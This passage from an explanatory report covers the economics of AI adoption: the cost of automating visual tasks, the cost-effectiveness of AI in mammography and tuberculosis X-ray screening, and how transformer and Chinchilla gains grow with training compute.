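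Near-perfect accuracy may cost even more than this fit predicts. G should be the floor, like L0 in the simpler scaling law, but its fitted value is −0.30. Taken literally, this means enough data and training would remove all error, even on ambiguous pictures. Li and colleagues say the formula describes only the range they tested.

### When partial automation beats full automation

A firm should keep improving its system as long as the next improvement saves more in wages than it costs. In symbols, it stops at the accuracy a where

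κ′(a) = δ · W · r′(a)

κ′(a) is the cost of a little more accuracy. W is the total pay for the task, δ is the share of the task that depends on sight, and r′(a) is the extra share of that visual work which the system takes over. The cost on the left hardly depends on how many people do the task, but the saving on the right grows in proportion to their pay.

Suppose a firm spends $10 million on a visual task over five years, and a supplier could sell the same system to ten such firms.

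| Share of work replaced | Cost of the system | Net saving, one firm | Net saving, ten firms sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $4 million | $4.0 million | $76 million |
| 91% | $6 million | $3.1 million | $85 million |
| 100% | $12 million | −$2.0 million | $88 million |

The single firm does best with the 80% system and keeps some of its inspectors. The ten firms together do best with full automation, because they pay for the last few points of accuracy only once.

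The study finds that when each firm builds its own systems, 10.8% of the pay for work that computer vision could do goes to work worth automating. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 points of this and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing. If one system served a whole industry group, a statistical category such as bakeries and tortilla makers, the share would rise to 96.7%. With one system per task for the whole economy, it would be 99.6%, including 95.8 points from full automation.

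Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run choice, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their estimates support this for firms that build their own systems and for tasks with many possible answers. Even when systems serve a whole industry group, zoologists would hand over about 72% of their work classifying animals, which the study assumes involves 260 categories, and none of it would be fully automatic. But airport security screeners, who choose among a handful of answers, would lose nearly all of their visual tasks to machines. If suppliers manage to share systems widely, the study's estimates point to full automation for most visual work.

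The newer estimate of 10.8% is less than half the earlier 23%, even though the newer model gives firms more options. Harsher assumptions probably explain the difference. The newer study requires the accuracy of a typical worker instead of the worst acceptable one, retrains systems six times a year instead of once, and puts five years of engineering at $3.5 million. It gets that figure by adjusting the cost of the same IBM project for wage growth since 2018, with no allowance for better software tools. The two studies also define the exposed work slightly differently, so their estimates give a rough range and do not show a decline over time.

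### Which costs hold firms back

Training is a small part of the cost in the example Thompson and colleagues use to illustrate their cost formula. A firm with 51,000 pictures wants to sort products into two categories with 96.5% accuracy. It needs 149,000 more pictures, which cost $93,423, while training the cheapest suitable network costs $9,611. If the $2.9 million of engineering from the bakery calculation is included, free training would reduce the total by about 0.3%.

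Svanberg and colleagues varied their assumptions one at a time. Changing the price of chips from $0.34 an hour, their main estimate, to anywhere between $0.10 and $1 made little difference. Data costs, engineering costs and the required accuracy mattered more, but no single change, not even cutting engineering costs by four-fifths, raised the share worth automating above 33%. Raising it further required combining several savings or selling the system in a different way.

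| Assumption | Share of exposed pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, each firm builds its own systems | 23% |
| The most favourable change to any single cost assumption | 33% |
| Free data, free compute and a small engineering team | 49% |
| One system per task for the whole economy, at full cost | 88% |

The third row is the most relevant to cheaper deep learning. In it, data and computing are free, and a firm pays only for two part-time engineers and a little expert advice. People would still do half of the exposed work, because it is scattered across so many small workplaces. Spreading the full cost over every user would make far more of the work worth automating than free data and computing would.

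Training costs matter more in the newer study, which assumes 1,000 rounds of trial training before a system is ready. But one of its parameters looks wrong. The study's table gives the chip's speed as 4 × 10^12 operations an hour, while Svanberg and colleagues use the same figure per second. If the study's calculations also used the hourly figure, it overstates the cost of training 3,600-fold, and more work would be worth automating than it reports.

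The slowest-falling cost also determines how quickly more tasks become worth automating. Computing gets cheaper quickly, but once it is a small part of the total cost, further falls hardly matter. Members of the same team make this point in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, where the "last mile" is the work of adapting a general system to one firm's needs. They add that costs have to fall exponentially for the share of tasks worth automating to rise linearly. In the 2024 study's simulations, if the cost of a whole system halved every year from 2022, half of the vision work would be worth automating by 2026. If the cost fell by 10% a year, less than half of the work would be worth automating by 2042.

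### Small firms and their suppliers

For most small firms, then, building a vision system doesn't make financial sense, and cheaper training won't change that. They can benefit only if another company sells them a finished one. The bakery's saving of $14,400 a year is too small to pay for a development team, but 44 such bakeries could together cover the engineering cost if each contributed its full saving.

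Svanberg and colleagues cite a low-end figure of 20% for the share of sales attempts that succeed in business software. At that rate, a supplier would have to approach 220 bakeries to sign up those 44, and the model includes none of the cost of doing so. Many firms resist changing how they work, and their employees may resist more. The supplier also needs training images, which are held by firms that may not want to share them.

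A system that works for one customer may also fail for the next. O*NET treats reading X-rays and ultrasound images as one task, but a program that finds broken bones will not necessarily find tumours. The estimates of 88% and 99.6% don't account for such differences, so they are upper limits. Some narrow markets do have shared systems, and the 2024 study cites NavTech's diamond-grading tool as an example. That market was still difficult. NavTech's was the only project on which the cost formula failed badly, and a system there got 45% of its test cases wrong.

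A successful supplier may be hard to challenge because it has already paid the fixed cost, serves each new customer for almost nothing, and collects more data as it grows. Brookings warns of natural monopolies, markets that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several could, and notes that its estimate of 88% depends on competitive prices. A monopolist could charge the bakery $14,000 a year for a system that saves it $14,400, leaving the bakery with a gain of only $400. The supplier's advantage comes from having many customers, and keeping it would take very little hardware.

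### Have general-purpose models overtaken these estimates?

Both studies estimate the cost of fine-tuning a small, specialised network. A firm can now instead send a photograph to a general-purpose vision-language model and ask in plain words whether the flour looks mouldy. This requires no labelled examples or training run, so two of the costs in the formula almost disappear if the model is accurate enough.

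*When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (Al-Hamadani, 2025) compares YOLO, a specialised detector, with general AI models on object detection, which means finding each object in a picture and drawing a box around it. On 5,000 everyday photographs, YOLO was right 91.2% of the time, compared with 68.5% for Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 and 71.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4, which were given no examples. On pictures of products YOLO had never been trained to recognise, it scored zero, while the general models found a little over half. The general models scored 75–85% on popular electronics but 25–40% on rare specialist equipment.

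The detector needed $10,800 of labelling for 100 kinds of object, plus $816 for training and hardware. Gemini cost $0.00025 per picture, against about $0.00004 for the detector once it was running. The detector therefore becomes cheaper after

$11,616 / ($0.00025 − $0.00004) ≈ 55 million pictures

or about 150,000 a day for a year. Few firms look at that many pictures, so the general model seems to win easily.

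This calculation leaves out the cost of mistakes, although the detector is right nine times in ten and the alternative is right just over two-thirds of the time. If each picture contains one object and each error costs ten cents to correct, the detector's 22.7-point advantage saves more than two cents a picture, and the detector pays for itself after about 500,000 pictures. If each error costs a dollar, it pays for itself after about 51,000.

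The comparison also includes only $300 of engineering for the detector and none for the general model. That may be enough for a test on a laptop, but the IBM project spent almost 6,000 times as much on development. Whether or not the model needed training, somebody has to install the camera, decide what happens when the model's confidence is low, and connect its output to the machine that removes bad products.

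A good general-purpose model thus brings a firm close to the third row of the cost table, where data is free, compute is nearly free, the team is small, and about half of the exposed work is worth automating. At Gemini's price, the bakery would pay only about $90 a year to check a thousand pictures a day. It would still lose money, because the small team costs about $720,000 over five years. That cost would have to fall by more than 90% for the bakery to break even.

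Svanberg and colleagues foresaw part of this. They argued that general models would not displace specialised ones because firms' own data would stay out of reach and because progress would slow as training costs rose. The second reason now looks weak, since developers kept paying and the models improved well past the versions that Al-Hamadani tested. The first is stronger. One manufacturer in their case studies wanted to identify its spare parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and no general model will have learned that catalogue from the internet. A firm can supply catalogue pictures with each request, but it then has to build and maintain the system that selects them.

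The estimates of 23% and 11% are therefore probably too low today for common objects and simple judgments, which a general model can already handle without the labelled data firms used to pay for. They may also be too low because software engineering was the largest cost in both studies, and AI systems now write a good deal of software. If this makes integration much cheaper, it will help small firms more than any further fall in the price of training a classifier.

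## Medical imaging: measured costs and benefits in clinics

A hospital that wants software to read its X-rays can buy a finished system from one of several suppliers. The suppliers can spread the fixed engineering cost, which ruled out a camera for the bakery, over many customers. The neural networks in these products are small by current standards. Researchers have tested some of the products on patients in randomised trials, which is still rare for deep learning.

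### The Swedish mammography trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally examine every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a trial that tested whether software could safely replace many of the second readings. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Like AlexNet, Transpara is a convolutional neural network.

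About a tenth of mammograms receive each score on the scale, so the AI group needed about 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of two, a cut of 45%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the measured cut in reading workload was 44.3% in the interim results, which covered the first 80,033 women, and 44.2% for all participants. These figures are for the number of readings, so the saving in hours may differ.

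The trial mainly tested whether fewer readings meant more missed cancers. Its primary measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last one. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women, 12% fewer than the control group's 1.76. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could easily explain the difference. But the researchers had set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and the upper end of the interval falls just inside that limit.

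Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it (sensitivity), and the rest were interval cancers. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (specificity), so the extra detection did not bring more false alarms.

The rise in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0, and only slightly from fewer interval cancers. Since the researchers formed the groups at random, both should have had about the same number of tumours. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found more than two years later, or never. Finding the first kind early may save lives, but finding the second kind, called overdiagnosis, leads to needless treatment. As Sánchez points out, the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Encouragingly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but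 not for those still confined to where they began, which are more likely to be harmless.

### Pricing a mammogram step by step

Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, estimated how the same software affects a health service's budget. They simulated 1,000 women until death, with a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74.

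They started with the cost of a reading. A radiologist costs €79 an hour and reads about 29 mammograms in that time, so one reading costs €2.70. The software licence costs €1.90 per mammogram. At the hospital they studied, in Linköping, a second radiologist reads only the 30% of mammograms with a score of 8 or more. The software therefore removes 0.7 readings per mammogram and saves

0.7 × €2.70 = €1.89

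which is almost exactly the price of the licence. The other costs are those of taking the pictures, calling women back for further tests and treating the cancers.

| Lifetime cost per 1,000 women | Two readers | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reading | €61,729 | €41,027 | −€20,702 |
| Software licence | €0 | €20,840 | +€20,840 |
| Other screening costs | €467,616 | €468,030 | +€414 |
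| Cancer treatment | €2,998,943 | €2,939,071 | −€59,872 |

Almost all of the saving, about €59 per woman, comes from treatment. Screening finds more tumours at an early stage, so the health service spends more on early cancers and much less on advanced ones. The women gain 10.8 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) in total. One QALY is a year in full health, so this is about four days each.

Lyth and colleagues kept the licence price fixed, but break-even prices can be estimated from their figures. If AI prevented no advanced cancers, the hospital would break even at about €1.85 per mammogram, slightly below the actual price. With the full treatment saving, it would break even at about €7.30.

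The treatment saving depends on the model's bold assumption that the total number of cancers is constant, so every extra cancer that AI finds at screening means one fewer interval cancer. Under that assumption, interval cancers fall by roughly half, but the completed trial later found 12% fewer. If the treatment saving shrank in the same proportion, the highest worthwhile price would be a little over €3. This correction is rough because it ignores both the benefit of finding some tumours a round earlier and the harm of overdiagnosis. The software would probably still save more than it costs, but by much less than the study suggests.

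### Why other studies disagree

*Cost-effectiveness requirements for implementing artificial intelligence technology* (Vargas-Palacios, Sharma and Sagoo, 2023), a British study, simulated replacing one of the two people who read each mammogram with a program called Mia. The software cost £4.72 per mammogram, compared with £5.90 for a human reading. Over a lifetime, the change saved £4.89 per woman and reduced her healthy life by less than an hour, but both differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The software would be worth using at a price of up to £5.50 per mammogram.

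The study also tested a version that was a few percentage points less accurate than two human readers. This software would not be worth using even if it were free, because it would save £21 per woman but lose health valued in the model at about £29. Increasing specificity from 97.3% to 99%, by contrast, raised the highest price worth paying to £8.85, because fewer false alarms mean fewer further tests.

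Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, reached a more favourable result for the same country. Using accuracy figures from a Swedish trial of another product, they found that replacing one of the two human readers with AI saved £31 per woman, and replacing both saved £160. Adding AI to two human readers gave the largest health gain but cost £73 more per woman, or £317,423 per QALY, far above the British threshold of £20,000.

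Much of the disagreement seems to come from the price of a human reading. Hill and Roadevin put it at £25.11, after adjusting for temporary staff, workload and the mix of professions, while the older study, by Vargas-Palacios and colleagues, used £5.90. The AI in Hill and Roadevin's study costs £5.91 per mammogram, including £2.02 for the licence and £3.89 for computer systems, governance and oversight. It would have saved nothing on reading at the older study's price, but with human readings at £25.11, doubling the cost of AI did not change which strategy came out best.

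Replacing every radiologist with AI can raise total costs even when each scan is cheaper. Goh, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, assumed that using AI alone would cut the price of a scan from 110 to 80 Singapore dollars. But false alarms among 10,000 women rose from 1,761 to 4,097, and total costs rose by 1.35 million dollars. The health gains were large enough to justify the extra cost by Singapore's usual standard. Using one radiologist with AI saved about 316,000 dollars and reduced false alarms to 1,225. Specificity affected the results more than the price of the scan or the software did.

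The software cost per scan also depends on how many patients a clinic screens. *Cost-effectiveness of using artificial intelligence versus polygenic risk score*, a US study that used software to predict cancer risk, assumed a cost of about $112 per mammogram, based on dividing each clinic's fixed fees among the roughly 230 women aged 40 whom the average clinic would screen in a year. A national programme can avoid this problem by negotiating a price per scan, but a small independent clinic may not be able to.

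### Reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis is an infection, usually of the lungs, that killed about 1.2 million people in 2024. Many people who have it do not cough, so health workers look for it with chest X-rays. Software scores each X-ray, and people who score above a chosen threshold give a sample of sputum, the mucus from their lungs, for a laboratory test. Many poor countries have too few radiologists to read the X-rays, so the case for software is stronger there than in Sweden.

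Three studies measured what screening by X-ray and software costs in the field. *Resources to implement general population mobile chest x-ray screening for tuberculosis* (Johnson, Isooba and colleagues, 2026) followed a large trial near Kampala, Uganda. *Comparative cost analysis of community-based tuberculosis screening* (Harkare, Verjans and colleagues, 2026) covers South Africa and Lesotho, and *Implementation costs and cost-effectiveness of ultraportable chest X-ray with artificial intelligence* (Garg, John and colleagues, 2025) covers north-eastern Nigeria. The table gives their results for this kind of screening, though the studies did not count exactly the same expenses.

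| Setting | People screened | Cost per person, with follow-up tests | Confirmed cases per 1,000 people | Cost per confirmed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 90,668 | $7.32 | 5.6 | $1,299 |
| South Africa and Lesotho | 20,023 | $20 | 3.6 | $5,454 |
| Nigeria | 5,297 | $11.60 | 15.3 | $758 |

The cost per case depends heavily on how common the disease is. In Uganda, it would double if the same number of tests gave half as many positive results. It also depends on how many X-rays each team takes. The Ugandan teams took about 47 a day. The cost per case would have been $3,833 at ten a day and $985 at 80 a day. But in South Africa and Lesotho, screening five times as many people would hardly have changed the cost per case, because the programme would have needed more staff and vehicles to reach them.

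The Nigerian study compared the software with asking people about their symptoms. Testing everyone with any symptom found 77 cases at $636 each, less per case than X-rays with AI. Combining both methods found 85 cases at $773 each, so each of the eight extra cases cost about $2,100. X-rays did better against the traditional question, whether someone has coughed for two weeks, which found 34 cases at $1,198 each. They would also match the broader symptom question if about 30% of the confirmed cases had no symptoms, compared with 10% in this group.

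*Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough* (MacPherson, Webb and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in Malawi that randomly assigned 1,462 clinic patients to usual care, HIV testing, or HIV testing with computer-read X-rays. The X-ray group started tuberculosis treatment after a median of one day, compared with 11 days under usual care. But the combined screening cost $19.92 more per person, and its estimated chance of being cost-effective in the short term was zero, even at a threshold of $1,200 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). HIV testing alone had an 84% chance of being cost-effective at that threshold.

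The trial lasted only eight weeks, which was too short to measure any later benefit from earlier treatment or fewer infections. Few participants had tuberculosis, which also made it hard to show a benefit. The software sorted people poorly, sending 68% of those with X-rays for a laboratory test, so it avoided less than a third of the tests.

Other studies did find savings. *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding* describes an analysis from the Philippines in which preventing the loss of one healthy year of life cost 43,376 pesos with AI and 47,667 with human readers. It also cites an assessment from India that found AI cheaper and more effective than routine care. The choice of comparison explains part of the difference. Where a programme would take X-rays anyway, software saves money if it costs less than a radiologist. In Nigeria, the alternative was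 asking about symptoms, which requires no equipment, so the benefits had to justify the cost of the whole X-ray unit.

Whether software costs less than a radiologist can depend on the number of scans and how the developer charges. Bashir, Kik and colleagues (2022), in *Economic analysis of different throughput scenarios and implementation strategies*, compared four software products in Pakistan, where a radiologist's reading cost $0.70 to $0.93. Two products with a one-off licence cost over $2 per X-ray at the lowest volume and under $0.30 at the highest. The two priced by number of scans were not cheaper than the radiologist at any volume. For a four-year national programme, they estimated that software would cost $2.7 million to $19.2 million, depending on the product, and radiologists $24 million.

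### What keeps clinics from using it

None of these budgets includes training compute. The supplier pays for it and recovers the money through the licence, so a clinic could save at most the licence fee if training became free. Hill and Roadevin estimate that AI costs £5.91 per mammogram in Britain, of which the licence is £2.02. In South Africa and Lesotho, software accounted for $0.80 of the $20 spent per person. Free software would have lowered the cost per case there by about 4%, from $5,454 to roughly $5,230.

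In poorer countries, the equipment around the software costs far more than the software itself. The Nigerian team paid $9,000 for its AI licence and $75,000 for a portable X-ray unit. Staff accounted for more than half of the South African budget, and vehicle hire was the largest expense in mountainous Lesotho. *Policies, practices, opportunities and challenges for tuberculosis screening* (Macpherson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 60 national programmes. Of those that answered the question about X-ray screening, 70% named equipment costs or funding as an obstacle. For the AI software, a third cited cost as an obstacle, 31% cited infrastructure and 29% cited poor internet connections. About a quarter said they already had enough radiologists. One in five had not heard of the technology, but the survey ran in 2021 and 2022, so that share has probably fallen.

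Machines may be underused after purchase. *TB elimination in Southern Africa* reports that teams in the region screen fewer people than vendors had estimated, that machines in Eswatini have maintenance problems, and that regulation slows the introduction of portable units in South Africa. Low use is expensive, as the Ugandan figures show.

Each site also has to test the software on its own patients and machines, and cheaper training does not cover that cost. The World Health Organization conditionally recommends computer reading of chest X-rays for people aged 15 and over, and six products met its standards in 2025, but it has set no universal score threshold, according to *Beyond overall accuracy*. In South Africa and Lesotho, researchers chose thresholds in advance but had to reset them because the scores depended strongly on the X-ray equipment.

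In Europe the equipment is already in place, and a shortage of radiologists encourages adoption. Britain has 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs. Hospitals there still have to meet medical-device rules, protect patients' data and monitor the software. Hill and Roadevin think that professional acceptance and patients' trust will also affect how fast the software spreads, especially where it replaces human readers. A British trial with nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites should show whether the Swedish results hold in Britain.

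Replacing readers could also make hospitals dependent on their suppliers. In one before-and-after study of colonoscopy that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes could explain the drop. But if the doctors lost skill, a hospital that stopped paying for its software could have worse readers than it had before adopting it, and the supplier could charge more at renewal.

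## The transformer: a technique that pays more on larger training runs

Training was a minor cost for the bakery and the hospital, but it is one of the largest for companies that develop language models, so they have much more to gain from a better training method. Nearly all language models now use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. In the worked example with three budgets, a better method multiplied everyone's compute by the same factor. The transformer instead seems to save a larger share of the compute on large training runs than on small ones.

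### What the transformer replaced

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Before 2017 a leading design was the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads text one token at a time, updates a fixed-size set of numbers that serves as its memory, and predicts the next token from that memory. It cannot process the thousandth token of a passage until it has finished the first 999. AI chips are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once, so a task that must be done in sequence can leave much of the chip idle.

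A transformer has no running memory of this kind. Its central operation, self-attention, compares each token directly with the earlier ones and calculates how much each earlier token should influence the prediction. In training, the whole passage is known in advance, so the chip can do this for every position at once. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) explains that the number of consecutive steps therefore no longer grows with the length of the text. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so a passage twice as long needs four times as many. Sanderson and colleagues think this overhead is why some researchers have found LSTMs more efficient at small scales.

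The transformer therefore has two possible advantages. It keeps chips busier, and it may need fewer operations to reach the same loss. Measurements in FLOP reflect only the reduction in operations, so they leave out part of what the owner of a large cluster gained.

### When a gain grows with compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss. A gain of 4 means that a quarter of the compute is enough. The gain may differ between small and large runs, so it is a function f(C) of the compute C that the old method needs. The new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C).

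Suppose both methods follow a scaling law with the same floor, and their losses above that floor are

old method: A1·C^(−a1)

new method: A2·C^(−a2)

The two reach the same loss when

A1·C^(−a1) = A2·(C/f)^(−a2)

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (A1/A2)^(1/a2) · C^(1 − a1/a2)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same for everyone. If a2 is larger than a1, the gain keeps growing with the size of the run, and on small enough runs it falls below 1, so the old method is better there.

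### Measuring the exponents

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT measured these exponents in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained a series of small LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, the largest with about 29 million weights, and searched for a good learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for each design. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. That gives

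1 − 0.067/0.093 ≈ 0.28

so the gain nearly doubles each time the compute an LSTM would need rises tenfold. At an easy loss threshold, the transformer needed six to eight times less compute than the LSTM, depending on the version of the paper. At a stricter one, it needed 26 times less.

The team also tested refinements made to the transformer since 2017 by taking a modern version and putting the older parts back one at a time. The modern way of encoding word order made training 44% more efficient than an older one, and the modern placement of the normalisation step made it 87% more efficient. Changing the learning rate schedule made less than 5% difference. Multiplying the separate estimates gives a gain of about 3.6 times, but a transformer with all the older parts restored needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues compare restoring a single older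 part to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in the original.

The refinements hardly changed the exponent either, which was 0.089 for the older transformer. The team did not test mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, but estimated from other research that they double efficiency. Even with that doubling included, the refinements since 2017 raised efficiency less than tenfold in total.

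### The Chinchilla correction

A second change, which requires no new design, also helps large runs most. A developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into size. With ten times the compute, a developer following their advice would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. The rule is named after Chinchilla, a model they trained using it.

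Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute that developers wasted by following the older advice. It gives these results:

| Training compute | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | none |
| 10^21 FLOP | 1.8 times |
| 10^23 FLOP | 7 times |

A laboratory training at 10^19 FLOP therefore gained nothing from the correction, while a leading developer following the older advice at 10^23 FLOP was wasting about six-sevenths of its compute.

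To estimate the whole gain between 2012 and 2023, the team extended its curves to about 10^22 FLOP, the size of a leading 2023 run on its trend line, and found a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule together contributed a factor of about 1,260, and everything else a factor of about 2.7. Because these factors multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where the two changes account for 88% of the gain.

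### What smaller developers gained

The best-known estimate of progress in training methods is much higher. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a roughly 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023. Part of that measured progress probably came from the fast growth of the leading training runs over the period, in which case the rate overstates the saving a small developer could expect on its own runs.

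*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, gives an example in which every developer switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the size of its training runs. Efficiency measured against an LSTM would appear to rise every year, even with no new inventions after 2018, because the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. A developer whose budget stayed the same would gain only once, at the switch.

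Using an earlier version of the MIT estimates, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 when training compute follows that of the leading runs, but only 155-fold when compute is held at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the transformer.

The exponents also show that the switch widened the gap between developers with different amounts of compute. A transformer trained with compute B matches an LSTM trained with an amount proportional to B^(a2/a1), or about B^1.39. If one developer has 100 times the compute of another, then after both switch, its advantage is equivalent to a 600-fold advantage with LSTMs. Both developers get better models, but the larger one gains more from the same published idea, which is a measurable form of hardware leverage.

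The effect on the loss gap is less clear. The table shows this gap, calculated from the published curves, for two developers a hundredfold apart.

| Compute of the two developers | Gap with LSTMs | Gap with transformers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP | 1.04 | 1.21 |
| 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP | 0.48 | 0.41 |

At the small scales tested, the transformer widened the quality gap between the two developers. At larger scales, the curves suggest that it narrowed the gap slightly, because both developers were getting close to the floor. So the small developer saved a smaller share of its compute than the headline rate, but did not necessarily fall further behind in quality.

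### How far the estimates can be trusted

The largest models in the experiments needed roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, so the 3,360-fold estimate relies on extending the curves across almost five powers of ten. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25%, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier version of the paper estimated a 6,930-fold gain, about twice the later figure. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in every case, so that finding is much more reliable than the estimate of the total gain.

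The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years finding the best settings for transformers but have published little on how to scale up an LSTM. The team tuned the LSTM's learning rates and found that a two-layer version did worse than a one-layer one, but a better recipe might still reduce the difference. Similarly, researchers thought for years that a simple training algorithm called SGD was far worse for transformers than its successor Adam, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. On the other hand, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, so the transformer could benefit little from its direct access to distant words, and the results may understate its advantage.

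The translation tests in the original transformer paper provide an independent check. Sanderson and colleagues used them to compare the compute of transformers with that of the best earlier systems. One transformer matched a system that had used 23 times as much compute, and a larger one roughly matched a system that had used 52 times as much. According to Forethought, the earlier version of the MIT estimates put the gain at this scale at about 91 times. The translation tests therefore support a large gain but suggest that the extrapolation may be too high. The comparison is inconclusive because the earlier systems were not plain LSTMs. The one behind the 52-fold figure was also an ensemble, which combines several networks and uses much more compute for a little extra accuracy.

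Sanderson and colleagues divide techniques into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at scale, and compute-independent ones, which help everybody. They tested several on two small versions of GPT-2, the larger with about 165 million weights. Three compute-independent techniques together reduced the compute needed by up to 3.5 times. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and barely changed the larger one. This difference is in the expected direction, but two small models cannot show how the gain behaves at the frontier. The classification also rested partly on which techniques appear in large models, and developers may choose techniques for other reasons. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), by a member of the team, estimates that compute-dependent techniques account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. That is a rough judgment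 based on the published record, since the experiments covered only a few techniques.

Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose mixture-of-experts transformers of the same design are trained with more compute every year. If their gain over an ordinary transformer is always twofold, as the MIT team assumes, they show no progress against that baseline but exponential progress against an LSTM. Both calculations are correct, but only the first describes what a developer that already uses transformers could gain by switching to mixture-of-experts.

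Even the twofold estimate may be too simple. Forethought cites later research that found a sevenfold gain from mixture-of-experts models at 10^22 FLOP, and other work that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The two estimates differ in size, but in both the gain grows with compute. If they are right, even more of the progress since 2017 has favoured large runs than the MIT team found.

Better data, by contrast, probably helps small training runs more than large ones. Forethought cites a study in which removing poor text helped small runs but hurt runs with enough compute. A small developer can also download a carefully selected dataset for free. The MIT experiments did not measure the effect of better data because they held the training text constant, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most software progress.

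OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. A programmer can now train nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides this roughly 600-fold fall in cost into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from fuller use of the chips and 8-fold from better data. The total is better supported than this division, which is a guess. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so people with tiny budgets have gained a great deal since the switch to transformers. Tests that measure loss on a fixed body of text miss much of this gain.

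### How companies measure their own progress

Outsiders often have only rumours and passing remarks about how fast efficiency is improving inside the leading companies. Whether large runs inflate these rates of improvement depends on how a company calculates them. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) works through an example with invented numbers.

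A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It then uses the scaling law of its 2025 methods to estimate how much compute they would have needed to match the newer model. If the estimate is 10^26 FLOP, the gain is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3 times. But this figure includes the benefit the new methods got from a larger run. To exclude that benefit, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP and estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match it. If the estimate is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain at constant compute is 2.5 times.

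The bias is modest here because compute only tripled between the measurements. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a technique yields a gain of 1.1 times when a company discovers it and 4 times after compute has grown a thousandfold. Measuring it only at the end would greatly overestimate what it could do for a company with a fixed set of chips. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, which would keep the bias small. He asks them to publish the data because nobody outside the companies can currently check.

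He asks whether AI systems could improve themselves rapidly without any new chips, and the short interval between measurements helps answer that. It helps a small developer much less, because a rate measured at 10^25 FLOP only describes how the methods perform at that scale. If a new technique depended on scale as strongly as the transformer, tripling the compute would raise its gain by about half. But its gain at 10^20 FLOP would be almost 90 times smaller than at 10^25 FLOP, and the technique might well make a small model worse.

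### Where techniques are invented

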